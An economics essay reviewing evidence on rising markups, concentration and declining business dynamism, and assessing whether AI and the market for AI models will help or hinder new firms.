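Cost of goods sold excludes most marketing and management, which companies report as overhead. Traina finds in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018) that these expenses are a growing share of firms' costs. When he counts them as variable costs, markups rise only modestly after 1980. In ProMarket's *Are Markups Increasing* (2018), he adds that the rise from 1980 to 2010 only matched the fall over the previous thirty years.

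Suppose a furniture maker with sales of $100 million cuts its production costs from $70 million to $55 million and spends the $15 million on advertising instead. Its profit stays the same, but its measured markup rises from 1.21 to 1.55. If it has to advertise more for every extra table it sells, the advertising belongs in marginal cost and most of the increase is not real. If one campaign works for any number of tables, the markup really has risen, but the extra margin only covers the cost of the campaign.

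De Loecker and colleagues reply that profits rose too. Overhead rose from 15% to 21% of total costs, but the average profit rate, after overhead and the cost of capital, still rose from 1% to 8% of sales. When they treat overhead as an input to production that firms cannot adjust quickly, the average markup still rises from roughly 1.0 to 1.3.

The profit figures are good evidence against the claim that overhead explains everything, but they depend on an assumed cost of capital and leave out whatever a company spent before it was listed. De Loecker and colleagues calculate that if founders expected only to break even, those early costs must have grown from about 1% of later sales to 8%. That would be a large new barrier to entry, but it fits poorly with Karahan and colleagues' finding that the average startup did not get larger.

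### What sales figures can reveal

Company accounts record sales in dollars, not units. Bond, Hashemi and colleagues argued in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (2021) that this can make the formula useless. A firm with market power has to lower its price to sell more, so 0.85% more output brings in less than 0.85% more revenue. A profit-maximising firm expands until the last dollar it spends on inputs brings in one dollar of revenue. In the example, 1% more input costs $700,000 and therefore adds $700,000 to revenue, or 0.70% of sales. An economist who estimates the elasticity from revenue gets 0.70 instead of 0.85, and the formula gives 0.70 / 0.70 = 1. It would give 1 whatever the true markup was, so any other estimate must come from some error or friction.

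De Loecker and colleagues' best defence is that markups rise in much the same way when they fix the elasticity at 0.85 for every firm and year instead of estimating it. The rise therefore comes from the growing gap between sales and cost of goods sold, which is visible in firms' accounts. *The hitchhiker's guide to markup estimation* (De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti, 2026) also concludes, partly from French data that include prices, that revenue data give the wrong level of markups but can still track their trend.

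Assuming a fixed elasticity is safe only if technology did not change. Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle (2026), in *Rising Markups or Changing Technology?*, use a long panel of American manufacturing plants and let the elasticity vary much more over time and between plants in the same industry. A plant that installs robots needs fewer workers and less variable spending for each dollar of sales, which looks like a higher markup if we assume the elasticity is constant. With the more flexible elasticities, the estimated rise in manufacturing markups is much smaller and may disappear. The difference between the two sets of estimates is also correlated with observable changes in technology, such as computer investment per worker.

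De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, maintain that markups rose and output elasticities did not. Foster and colleagues counter that elasticities fell at many plants, which an average for a broad sector can miss. Their plant data are the better evidence for manufacturing but do not cover services, where most Americans work.

### The companies missing from the original estimate

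Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) make the most damaging criticism so far. They accept the original article's method but question its sample. In a comment under the same title, they report that the article's computer code dropped 27% of the available observations, which the article does not mention. The dropped observations that matter are from companies that do not report overhead separately, including Ford, Delta and UPS.

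With those companies restored, the average markup rises slowly until 2008 and then steeply, and almost all of the rise comes from finance. The database counts a lender's interest income as sales but usually omits its interest payments from cost of goods sold, which inflates its measured markup. The estimated markup of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance, the average rises from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016. Markups within existing firms fall on average, and the whole increase comes from sales moving to firms with higher markups.

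De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger replied in October 2025 that small drug companies with costs but almost no sales had distorted the new results. Benkard and colleagues then dropped every drug company and got nearly the same result as before. Their rejoinder also reports that removing only the disputed observations still leaves a rise half as large as the original, according to a summary by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025), *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*.

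That seems to rule out the drug-company explanation, but it doesn't show that the full sample is the right one to use. A company that doesn't report overhead separately may be including it in cost of goods sold, which would make its markup look lower than that of an identical company that separates the two. Benkard and colleagues say they could find no good reason to leave such companies out, but this would be one, and it raises again the question of how to treat overhead.

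| Estimate for the United States | Average markup, start | Average markup, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| De Loecker and colleagues, main estimate | 1.21 (1980) | 1.61 |
| The same, with overhead as an input to production | about 1.0 (1980) | about 1.3 |
| The same, weighted by cost of goods sold | about 1.15 (1980) | about 1.35 |
| Their calculation of Traina's measure | 1.08 (1980) | 1.18 |
| Benkard and colleagues, full sample without finance | just under 1.30 (mid-1980s) | about 1.35 |

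Other methods also show some increase. *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences* (Döpper, MacKay and colleagues, 2022) estimates markups from how shoppers respond to prices in more than 100 categories of consumer products, rather than from company accounts. Markups rose by about 30% between 2006 and 2019, mainly because marginal costs fell, while prices rose only slightly after inflation. Nathan Miller, who worked on both that study and the comment on De Loecker's sample, reviews research on individual industries in *Rising Market Power* and attributes most long-run change to technology.

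In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Not the worst news…* (2024), Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu conclude that the evidence does not show a widespread decline in competition. Baker and Scott Morton object that studies with very different methods and weaknesses all point towards rising market power. But the studies do not measure the same thing, and most cannot separate markups that rose because costs fell from markups that rose because a competitor disappeared. This makes their agreement less persuasive, since the two kinds of increase have different implications for a founder.

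### National, local and product-market concentration

Concentration is easier to calculate than a markup, but the result depends on how one defines the market. For example, ten towns might each have a single hardware shop of the same size. A chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the sales in each. The Herfindahl index (the sum of squared market shares) falls from 1 to 0.5 in each town. Nationally, the chain has 50% of sales and each old shop has 5%, so the index rises from 0.10 to 0.275.

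Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found this pattern in much of the American economy in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021). Since 1990, national concentration had risen in most industries while local concentration had fallen, and when an industry's largest firm opened a branch, the local market usually became less concentrated. Their data come from a commercial database that estimates the sales of many small businesses. Smith and Ocampo (2025), in *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration*, use Census records of what each shop sells, which are more reliable for retail. They find that local retail concentration rose almost in parallel with national concentration. If the old hardware shops close after a chain arrives, each town again has only one seller, and that seller is the same chain in every town.

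Industry categories can mislead in a similar way, because products in one industry may not compete. *Concentration in Product Markets* (Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang, 2021) uses surveys of what American households bought between 1994 and 2019 to define markets narrowly, roughly as an antitrust court would. About 42% of these markets were highly concentrated, far more than industry data suggest, but concentration had been falling. It rose only when measured across broad sectors. The paper attributes this difference to strong companies expanding into neighbouring products, which added a competitor to each market while spreading the same companies across more of the sector. The surveys cover only consumer purchases, not what businesses buy from each other.

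The entry rate doesn't count the hardware chain's new branch or an established company's new product, so customers can gain more choice while the rate falls. This weakens the inference from fewer new firms to less competition, as well as the reverse inference.

Over a longer period, the largest corporations' share has risen steadily. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) calculates from tax records that the top 1% of American corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. It rose more in industries that spent heavily on research and information technology, and those industries' output also grew faster.

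These figures measure the size of corporations across the economy, not how much choice buyers have in any market, but they are hard to reconcile with the simple story that concentration suppresses entry. In Hopenhayn and colleagues' reconstruction, entry rose in the decades before 1978, when concentration was also rising. A cause that started in the 1980s, such as weaker antitrust enforcement, cannot explain why concentration began rising fifty years earlier, though it could have made the later rise steeper.

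### Did industries with rising markups lose more dynamism?

Market power could slow an economy even if it doesn't keep founders out. As in Firooz and colleagues' model, a firm with market power passes on only part of a cost saving, so it gains fewer customers and hires fewer people than a firm in a competitive market would. De Loecker and colleagues argue that rising markups therefore reduce the movement of jobs between firms. The model in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey, 2021) reproduces both the rise in markups and the fall in dynamism when technology and market structure both change.

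A model built to match both trends cannot show that one caused the other. A more direct test is whether entry and job reallocation fell most in the industries where markups rose most, as they should have if market power reduces dynamism. *Markups and Business Dynamism across Industries* (Albrecht and Decker, 2026) compares changes in markups and dynamism from the 1980s to the 2010s, using several measures of each. It finds no systematic negative relationship. Positive relationships are more common, meaning that dynamism tended to hold up better in industries where markups rose more.

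At the national level, the rise in markups also coincided only loosely with the fall in entry. The Federal Reserve's *Rising Markups and Declining Business Dynamism* (2024), an earlier version of the test, compares yearly data for each series with its 1980–1984 average. In 1987 the average markup was 8% above its baseline, but an employment-based entry rate was 21% above its own. By 1992 markups were 13% above baseline and entry was 17% below, while job reallocation was still 6% above. Single years are volatile, but markups had been rising for several years before entry fell.

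The missing correlation is only limited evidence against a relationship. If markups are measured as badly as critics think, a true relationship would be hard to detect, although random errors would not reverse it. A force that affected every industry equally would not show up in a comparison between industries. High margins also attract founders, as the free-entry condition implies, so market power might deter entry in some industries while high profits encourage it in others.

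Even so, the prediction that AI will reduce entry by raising markups relies on a link between markups and entry that did not appear across industries over three decades. Firooz and colleagues' finding that markups rose more in industries with more AI hiring therefore does not imply that those industries will have fewer startups.

### What would settle the dispute

The shift of sales towards firms with high measured markups is well established, because it appears in both De Loecker's sample and the fuller one. The growing national share of the largest corporations is also well established. If AI favours firms that are already large and profitable, it would continue these trends. Markups probably did not rise broadly among ordinary firms, and a general decline in competition remains unproven.

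The biggest data gap is in services. Outside manufacturing, the Census Bureau's plant-level surveys mostly record only sales and wages, and markups estimated from so little data look strange. In De Loecker and colleagues' Census estimates, the average markup for wholesalers was around 14 in 1982 and 6 in 2012, compared with about 1.15 in company accounts. With records of service firms' materials, software and other purchased inputs, economists could run the test that Foster and colleagues ran on factories. Data on prices and quantities would help even more, by showing whether margins widened because costs fell or because prices rose.

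Companies could also report overhead that grows with sales, such as commissions and online advertising, separately from overhead that doesn't. This distinction matters more as firms adopt AI, because measured markups can rise simply because firms replace production workers with software they book as overhead.

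## Whether intangible capital and slower diffusion of knowledge caused the decline

Software rose from about 3% of American corporate investment in 1980 to 18% by the late 2010s. It raises a company's fixed costs and lowers its marginal cost, and some economists argue that this change kept new firms out. Others argue that leading firms' methods stopped spreading to the firms behind them. If software kept new firms out, AI's effect on entry depends on how firms pay for AI and how well they use it. If the cause was that methods stopped spreading, the effect depends on whether AI spreads what the best firms know.

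### How software can keep out a better product

Suppose an entrant invents a better version of a product. Each unit costs $1.00 to make, and customers will pay 10% more for it than for the incumbent's version. If the incumbent's costs were also $1.00, the entrant would win the market. But the incumbent has installed software that cuts its marginal cost to $0.80. The entrant can't charge less than $1.00 without losing money, and at that price customers would find the old version equally attractive at about 91 cents. The incumbent charges 90 cents, keeps its customers and earns 10 cents a unit towards the cost of its software.

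If the software costs the incumbent 5 cents a unit, the lowest price it can charge without losing money is 85 cents. The entrant's product would then have to be about 18% better to win. If the improvement is smaller, customers pay less today, but they never get the better product and later inventors can't build on it.

This is the central mechanism in the model of De Ridder (2019), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*. Each firm chooses how far to cut its marginal cost, and pays

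software cost = wage × φ × (1/s² − 1)

where s is the share of the original marginal cost that remains. Cutting marginal cost by 10% costs 0.23 × φ × the wage, and cutting it by 20% costs 0.56 × φ × the wage. The firm pays this however much it sells. A low φ means that the firm is good at using software. Firms get their φ at birth and keep it for life.

In the American version of the model, the average invention improves a product by 6%, and large improvements are rare. De Ridder's formula then implies that when a challenger's break-even price is 5% above the incumbent's, about 42% of inventions are good enough for the challenger to win. When it is 18% above, as in the example, the share falls to about 5%.

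Founders have less reason to try when they expect to lose more often. In the earlier example of free entry, an attempt with a 5% chance of success was worth $100,000. If a low-cost incumbent halves that chance, an attempt is worth $50,000.

### What the model reproduces

De Ridder uses accounts from 11,750 listed American firms for 1979–2015 and tax records from about 1.1 million French firms for 1994–2016. Firms don't report which of their costs are fixed, so he infers them:

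fixed costs / sales = (1 − 1/markup) − profit / sales

A firm with a markup of 1.25 keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales after paying its marginal costs. If its profit is 8 cents, the other 12 cents must have covered fixed costs. By this measure, fixed costs rose from about 13% to 23% of total costs in the United States and from about 9.5% to 14% in France.

He then introduces a small group of new firms that are better at using software. In the American version, 7.9% of entrants have a φ 26% below everyone else's. These firms have lower costs and higher margins, so they do more research and take over more products. Other firms increasingly face one of them when they try to enter a market.

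| Change | US model | US data | French model | French data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs as a share of total costs (fitted) | +10.6 points | +10.6 points | +4.5 points | +4.5 points |
| Entry rate (fitted) | −4.6 points | −5.8 points | −1.1 points | −3.8 points |
| Annual productivity growth | −0.3 points | −0.9 points | −0.1 points | −1.3 points |
| Average markup | +14.6 points | +27 points | +5.6 points | +11 points |
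| Job reallocation rate | −36% | −23% | −18% | −23% |

De Ridder's model reproduces nearly four-fifths of the American fall in firm entry, but this is weak evidence that software caused the fall. De Ridder chose the number of skilled entrants and the size of their advantage to match the fall in entry and the rise in fixed costs as closely as possible. Even so, the model produces less than a third of the French fall in entry.

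The results he did not fit the model to match are more informative. The model produces about a third of the American slowdown in productivity growth and half of the rise in markups. It also helps explain why growth slowed while companies spent more on research. Among American listed firms that do research, average research spending rose from 2.5% of sales to 8.7%, and in the model it rises from 2.5% to 7.8%. The extra research yields little because a few firms do most of it and face diminishing returns, and because low-cost incumbents keep some inventions off the market.

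The American estimate of fixed costs uses De Loecker and colleagues' markups, which Benkard and colleagues have since disputed. If markups rose less, fixed costs by this measure also rose less. However, De Ridder finds similar trends with other measures of fixed costs, and the model's growth slowdown becomes larger when he holds markups constant. Fixed costs are directly linked to software spending, but only modestly. American firms that spend 10% more on software relative to their sales have fixed costs about 0.9% higher, and the figure falls to about 0.2% when he follows the same firms over time. A weak link is not surprising, because software budgets are only one part of intangible capital.

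### Large firms in more markets

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents*, suppose that some firms are permanently more efficient than others and that each additional product or location is harder to manage than the last. If management gets easier, perhaps because of better information technology, the efficient firms expand into more markets, and productivity grows quickly while they do.

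Then growth slows, because anyone with a new idea is more likely to face an efficient competitor. In the fitted model, an invention makes a product about 25% better, and efficient firms have an 18% productivity advantage. An ordinary firm with a new invention can charge a markup of 1.25 against another ordinary firm but only 1.05 against an efficient one, so its margin before overhead drops from 20% of sales to 5%. Unlike De Ridder's entrant, it still wins the market, but it earns only about a quarter as much before overhead.

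Aghion and colleagues ask how much of the actual slowdown this could explain. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing, trade and services rose from 0.8% in 1988–1995 to 2.1% in 1996–2005, then fell to 0.4%. Meanwhile, the sales share of the largest firms, about 20 in a typical industry, rose from 46% to 58%. Their model reproduces that rise if the cost of managing many products falls by 19%, which lowers long-run growth by 0.25 percentage points, or if the efficient firms' advantage widens by 4%, which lowers it by 0.63 points. Growth actually fell by 0.42 points between the first and last periods, so the first change would explain more than half of the slowdown and the second more than all of it.

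The model also predicts that markups fall within firms while sales move to firms with higher markups. Benkard and colleagues found this pattern when they restored the missing companies to the American data. But the number of firms in the model is fixed, with no firms entering or closing, so it can explain why inventing became less rewarding but produces no entry rate to compare with the real one.

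In both models, some firms are better than others. Danial Lashkari, Arthur Bauer and Jocelyn Boussard find that larger French firms use information technology more intensively, which suggests that size matters too. If a company needs proportionally more of the technology as it grows, cheaper computing favours large firms even when all firms are equally good at using it. Nicolas Crouzet and Janice Eberly studied leading listed American firms and linked intangible capital to both higher productivity and more market power, so the same software can lower a company's prices and make it harder for rivals to compete.

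### When followers stop catching up

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who compiled the list of ten facts about declining dynamism, think the main cause was slower knowledge diffusion, meaning that leading firms' methods spread more slowly to other firms. In their model, a leader and a follower compete in each market. Both can do research to get ahead, and the follower sometimes catches up by learning from the leader. Firms do the most research when they are close, because a small improvement can win the market. A follower that is far behind has little hope of catching up, so it stops trying, and the leader then has less need to do research.

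A simplified example with invented numbers shows how slower learning reduces entry. Each year, one firm pulls ahead in 10% of the markets where two rivals are level, and the follower catches up in 10% of the markets where one is ahead. In the long run, half of all markets are level. If all markets have the same number of firms, and new firms are 12% of firms in level markets and 6% in the others, the overall entry rate is 9%.

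Suppose instead that followers catch up in only 5% of markets a year. Only a third of markets are level in the long run, and the entry rate falls to 8%. Founders also see that catching up with a leader takes 20 years on average, instead of ten. If that lowers entry in the unequal markets from 6% to 4.5%, the overall rate falls to 7%. In *Ten Facts*, Akcigit and Ates call the first kind of decline a composition effect and the second an incentive effect.

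Slower diffusion of knowledge doesn't necessarily reduce innovation. A lead that lasts longer is worth more, which gives closely matched competitors a reason to innovate more. Whether this incentive outweighs the discouraging effect depends on the model's parameter values, so the argument needs data as well as theory.

Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, fit a model of this kind to the American economy and use it to compare possible causes of the decline, including slower diffusion, lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies and higher entry costs. They check which causes reproduce the observed direction and pace of the most trends. Higher entry costs, for example, would reduce the number of startups but would not directly cause existing followers to fall further behind. Slower diffusion reproduces most of the trends, including the wider productivity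 gap between leaders and followers.

This is a good reason to take the explanation seriously, but nobody observes how fast followers learn. Akcigit and Ates infer from the other trends that learning slowed, since a slowdown would produce them. A cause they left out of their comparison might produce the same trends.

### The evidence from patents and inventors

Patents provide more direct evidence. Akcigit, Ates and Chikis (2023), in *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape*, report that the firms with the most patents hold a growing share of all patents, partly because they buy more of them from other firms, while entrants' share has fallen. Patents increasingly cite earlier patents of the same firm, as one would expect if companies were learning less from each other. A larger share of patents ends up in court. Markups and concentration are higher in industries where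 a few firms hold more of the patents, though this could be because successful firms both patent more and earn more.

Some of the purchases may be defensive. In a summary of the research, the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes large firms buying promising patents and then stifling the technology so that no one uses it.

A growing share of inventors also work for companies that have more than 1,000 employees and are over 20 years old. Patents by inventors at these companies receive fewer citations than those by inventors at young firms. Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag traced inventors' employment histories and estimate that the rate at which inventors start companies fell by 44% over 15 years. That is a serious loss, since inventors' startups tend to grow faster than others.

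These trends are consistent with slower diffusion, but also with De Ridder's model, in which knowledge spreads as easily as ever when a new product succeeds. In that model, firms that are good at using software still do most of the research, so they would employ most of the inventors and own most of the patents. Demography could also explain part of the shift, because as the average age of firms rises, more people of every occupation work for firms over 20 years old. Ageing alone does not as easily explain why patents cite their owner's earlier work more often.

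Patents also can't explain much of the decline in entry directly. Entry fell in every major sector, including retail and construction, where few firms patent anything. Slower diffusion could have reduced the number of new shops only if it also affected unpatented know-how, such as how to manage stock or choose locations. The two explanations start to overlap here, because a retailer's private logistics system, for example, is both an intangible asset and knowledge that hasn't spread. De Ridder stresses that firms usually build software for their own use and rarely patent it, so competitors learn little from it.

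### Too many explanations for one decline

Demography accounts for between a third and all of the fall in firm entry, depending on the estimate. In De Ridder's model, software accounts for nearly four-fifths. These shares add up to more than 100% because the demographic models leave out software, and De Ridder's leaves out demographic change by holding the labour force constant. If demography caused a third of the fall, he should have fitted his model to the remaining 3.9 percentage points instead of all 5.8.

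The timing suggests separating the early decline in entry, which software explains poorly, from the later decline. In De Ridder's model, entry rises at first when firms that are good at using software appear, because a new firm might turn out to be one of them, while few incumbents are. Productivity growth peaks after eight years, and entry then falls well below its starting level. In the United States, however, entry was already falling in the 1980s, before the productivity boom began in the mid-1990s.

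This explanation fits the years after 2000 much better, including the declines in high-tech entry and in fast-growing young firms that demography does not explain. De Ridder also cites a study of Belgium by Gert Bijnens and Jozef Konings, in which dynamism fell most in industries that use information technology heavily. Slower population growth probably caused much of the long, broad decline, and software, slower diffusion or both probably made it worse after 2000, particularly in technology. None of the models discussed here has been fitted with all three causes together, so this division is a judgement rather than an estimate.

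### Is AI a fixed cost or a service?

De Ridder's model doesn't include AI, but it suggests that AI's advantage to large firms depends on how much of its cost is fixed. Paying for AI by the token gives them little advantage, but the fixed cost of fitting an AI model to a company's own records and software favours them because they can spread it over more sales.

AI can also lower the cost of building software, but this reduces the incumbent's advantage only if it helps the entrant more. In the example, the incumbent breaks even at a price of 85 cents and the entrant at $1.00. If AI lets the entrant write its own software and lowers its break-even price to 90 cents, its product has to be only about 6% better than the incumbent's, instead of 18%. With the American version's distribution of inventions, its chance of success rises from about one in twenty to more than one in three. If AI instead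 cuts both firms' break-even prices by 10%, the entrant still needs a product that is 18% better.

Firms that buy the same technology can get different results from it. De Ridder cites research by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, who found that American-owned establishments in Europe got more out of information technology than others. Establishments also became better at using it after an American company bought them, which suggests the difference lay in management. If the same is true of AI, a few well-run firms could pull ahead of their competitors even though they all rent the same models.

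The number of new firms that use the technology well makes an enormous difference in the model:

| Share of entrants that are good at using software | Change in US households' welfare |
|---|---|
| 8% (the fitted value) | −8.9% |
| 10% | −7.5% |
| 25% | +2.0% |
| 50% | +20.1% |

Entry follows a similar pattern, falling sharply when a small minority of entrants gain an advantage and rising above its original level when enough of them do. The same technology can therefore raise or lower entry. An AI system that follows plain instructions could give far more than 8% of founders this advantage, which is the best argument that AI will differ from earlier business software. The percentages are based on past software and aren't forecasts for AI.

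Recent surveys do not show whether AI is a service that companies buy for occasional tasks or an asset they reorganize around. The light use that Bonney and colleagues found looks more like the former, but companies may have barely begun to reorganize.

A startup boom in the first years of AI could still be followed by a decline in entry, once the founders who use AI best have become the incumbents. When De Ridder introduces the skilled firms gradually in the model, the entry rate rises by 0.7 percentage points over three years before its long fall.

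### Does AI spread know-how or lock it in?

If slower diffusion caused the decline, AI could help reverse it by helping followers learn what leaders know. In the simplified example, if AI raised the share of markets in which followers catch up each year from 5% to 15%, 60% of markets would be level in the long run. The entry rate would then be 9.6%, even if founders' behaviour within each kind of market stayed as it was at the start.

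AI probably speeds up the spread of written know-how. The owner of a single bakery can ask a chatbot how chains forecast demand, schedule deliveries or negotiate with suppliers, and get help putting the advice into practice. But leading firms can use AI too, so it narrows the gap only if the firms behind them gain more from it.

Much of what leading firms know is private, such as a bakery chain's sales records, and a chatbot trained on public text can't supply it. Leaders may also become more secretive. When AI makes published methods easy to copy, a company has more reason to keep its methods in private software than to describe them in a patent or a research paper.

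AI could also reduce how much know-how employees take with them when they leave. Know-how often spreads when an experienced manager moves to a competitor or starts a company. If a firm trains a model on its managers' decisions, more of that know-how stays in a system the firm owns. A departing manager may know how to use the system without being able to rebuild it. This effect is speculative, but it would slow the diffusion of knowledge even if every firm had access to the best general models.

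Productivity data could show which effect is stronger. If AI spreads know-how, the productivity gap between leading and following firms should narrow most in industries that use AI heavily, and followers should catch up sooner after a leader pulls ahead. Inventors' careers might give an earlier sign. Inventors who can use AI to build and test a product need a large employer's staff less, so the rate at which inventors found firms should recover. If that rate keeps falling as AI improves, large firms probably still hold the data and equipment inventors need.

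## Whether the market for AI models is open to new suppliers

In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a single AI supplier can take most of what AI saves its customers and keep some founders from starting businesses, but only if customers have no other supplier. In a contestable market, where a new supplier can realistically displace the present leaders, high prices attract competitors. AI reaches a new business through four layers: chips, the cloud companies that rent out computing power, models, and the applications people use. If any layer is closed to new suppliers, AI could be expensive, so each layer needs its own test.

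### Chips and cloud

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors at 90% in 2023. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) cites newer estimates of 80–90% for AI training chips. Even if a competitor makes a good chip, AI engineers would have to rework much of their software to use it, because that software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system.

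Nvidia's most serious competition comes from its largest customers, and so far mainly from Google, which was already a very large company. Google has its own AI chips, called TPUs, and its partner Broadcom doubled the TPU computing power it shipped in a single quarter, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. They also report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

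In cloud computing, Amazon had 30% of the world market in the second quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, a combined 63%. The OECD puts the top three's share at 74% for 2023, but the two figures come from different sources, so the difference doesn't show that concentration fell.

Newcomers have done better at the narrower business of running AI models for other companies. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. The number of companies listed there as running models rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Most of the new ones run open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and offer to customers.

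Few companies, and no startups, can afford to build computing capacity on the scale of the leading clouds. The OECD cites capital spending of $400 billion by the five biggest American technology firms in 2025 and a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. By October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to about $740 billion that year, according to figures in Fortune. But several firms are building at once, and if they build too much, they will have to compete for customers to rent the capacity.

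### How many developers can compete

The OECD counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453.

That count includes models regardless of quality, so the OECD also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier. It scores each text model on a weighted index of common benchmarks and records the price per token that customers pay through the cloud. For each month, it finds the cheapest model at each level of quality. Suppose model A scores 50 and costs $1 per million tokens, model B scores 60 and costs $3, and model C scores 55 and costs $4. A and B are on the frontier, but C isn't, because B is both better and cheaper. The number of developers on the frontier rose from two to eight over three years, and they include specialised newcomers as well as large technology companies.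 Models usually stay on the frontier for only a few months.

A developer can reach this frontier with a cheap, modest model, so it doesn't follow that eight developers can build the best model. The newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantial suppliers of closed models, whose weights stay private. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October that Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score that month on Epoch AI's general index of capability, with Google close behind. Anthropic set a new record within three weeks.

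Nearly all the recent entry has been in open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues count 85 developers on OpenRouter by December 2025, about twice as many as in January. Of these, 75 published their weights. The number with closed models had stayed at ten since April.

### Why prices fell

The OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. The index adjusts for quality, so replacing a model with a better one at the same price counts as a price cut.

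Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, build a similar index from OpenRouter data and show where the decline comes from. They estimate how a model's price depends on its capability, its speed, how much text it can handle at once, whether it reasons before answering and whether its weights are open. The price change that these features don't explain is the change at constant quality.

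| What the measure follows | Source | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| All language models, adjusted for quality | OECD | About −50% a year |
| Models on OpenRouter, adjusted for quality | Zhang and colleagues | −71% a year |
| The cheapest model as good as GPT-4 | Demirer and colleagues | Down a thousandfold in two years |
| The average price buyers paid per token | Zhang and colleagues | −17% a year |
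| Models already on sale, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | +11% a year |

The last row is the most informative. Developers rarely cut a model's price once it is on sale. Prices fall because someone releases a better or cheaper model and buyers move to it. The average price paid has fallen much more slowly than the quality-adjusted price because buyers have spent most of the savings on better models.

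The decline in prices therefore depends on new models continuing to arrive. There is no evidence in the record that the remaining suppliers would lower their prices by themselves if new models stopped arriving. The thousandfold fall in prices also overstates competition among the most capable models, because dozens of developers can now match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but very few can match the best models of 2026.

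### Short leads and loyal customers

No model leads for long. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had come out by February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year. Zhang and colleagues find that a model near the frontier loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year.

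Companies lose their positions less often than this turnover among models suggests, because a company can stay near the top for years by replacing its own models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of other companies' models hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries from one model to the next loses about 40–50% of its value a year, which is fast for an asset but much slower than the decline of any single model.

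Researchers disagree about how often customers change supplier. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the share a model loses to newer models from other companies. But MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Andrey Fradkin presented work on this market, reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from another developer's users.

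Market growth explains part of the difference. Total revenue on OpenRouter grows about twelvefold in a typical frontier model's first year, so a model can lose most of its share without losing many customers. The median frontier model still on sale after a year brought in only 8% less revenue than at the start. New suppliers have been able to grow by winning new spending, but once market growth slows, they will have to take customers from other suppliers.

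New suppliers could find it difficult to enter the market. In data from Microsoft's cloud, about half of firms used a single model in mid-2025, and most of the others used one model for more than 90% of their work. This suggests that few firms play suppliers off against each other, though firms that rely on one model at a time may still be able to switch.

OpenRouter probably makes the market look more open than it is. Its customers use it partly because they can change models by editing one line of code, and large companies with negotiated contracts mostly buy elsewhere. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Even on OpenRouter, the ten largest models took 88% of paid revenue in the median week.

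### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models limit what leading developers can charge. If a closed model's price rises too far, customers who don't need the best model can switch to an open one, and the companies that run it compete on price. When several clouds sell the same closed model, they charge almost exactly the same price, so customers don't get the same protection.

How much protection open-weight models give depends on how good they are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The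 best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open-weight models lag further behind on other tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on cybersecurity for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's running list of such comparisons, *Open-weight models*, also includes a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs.

| Open-weight models and test | Date | Lag |
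|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon's Ergo, general index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open models, furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Best open models, average on a general index (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open models, average on a general index (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |

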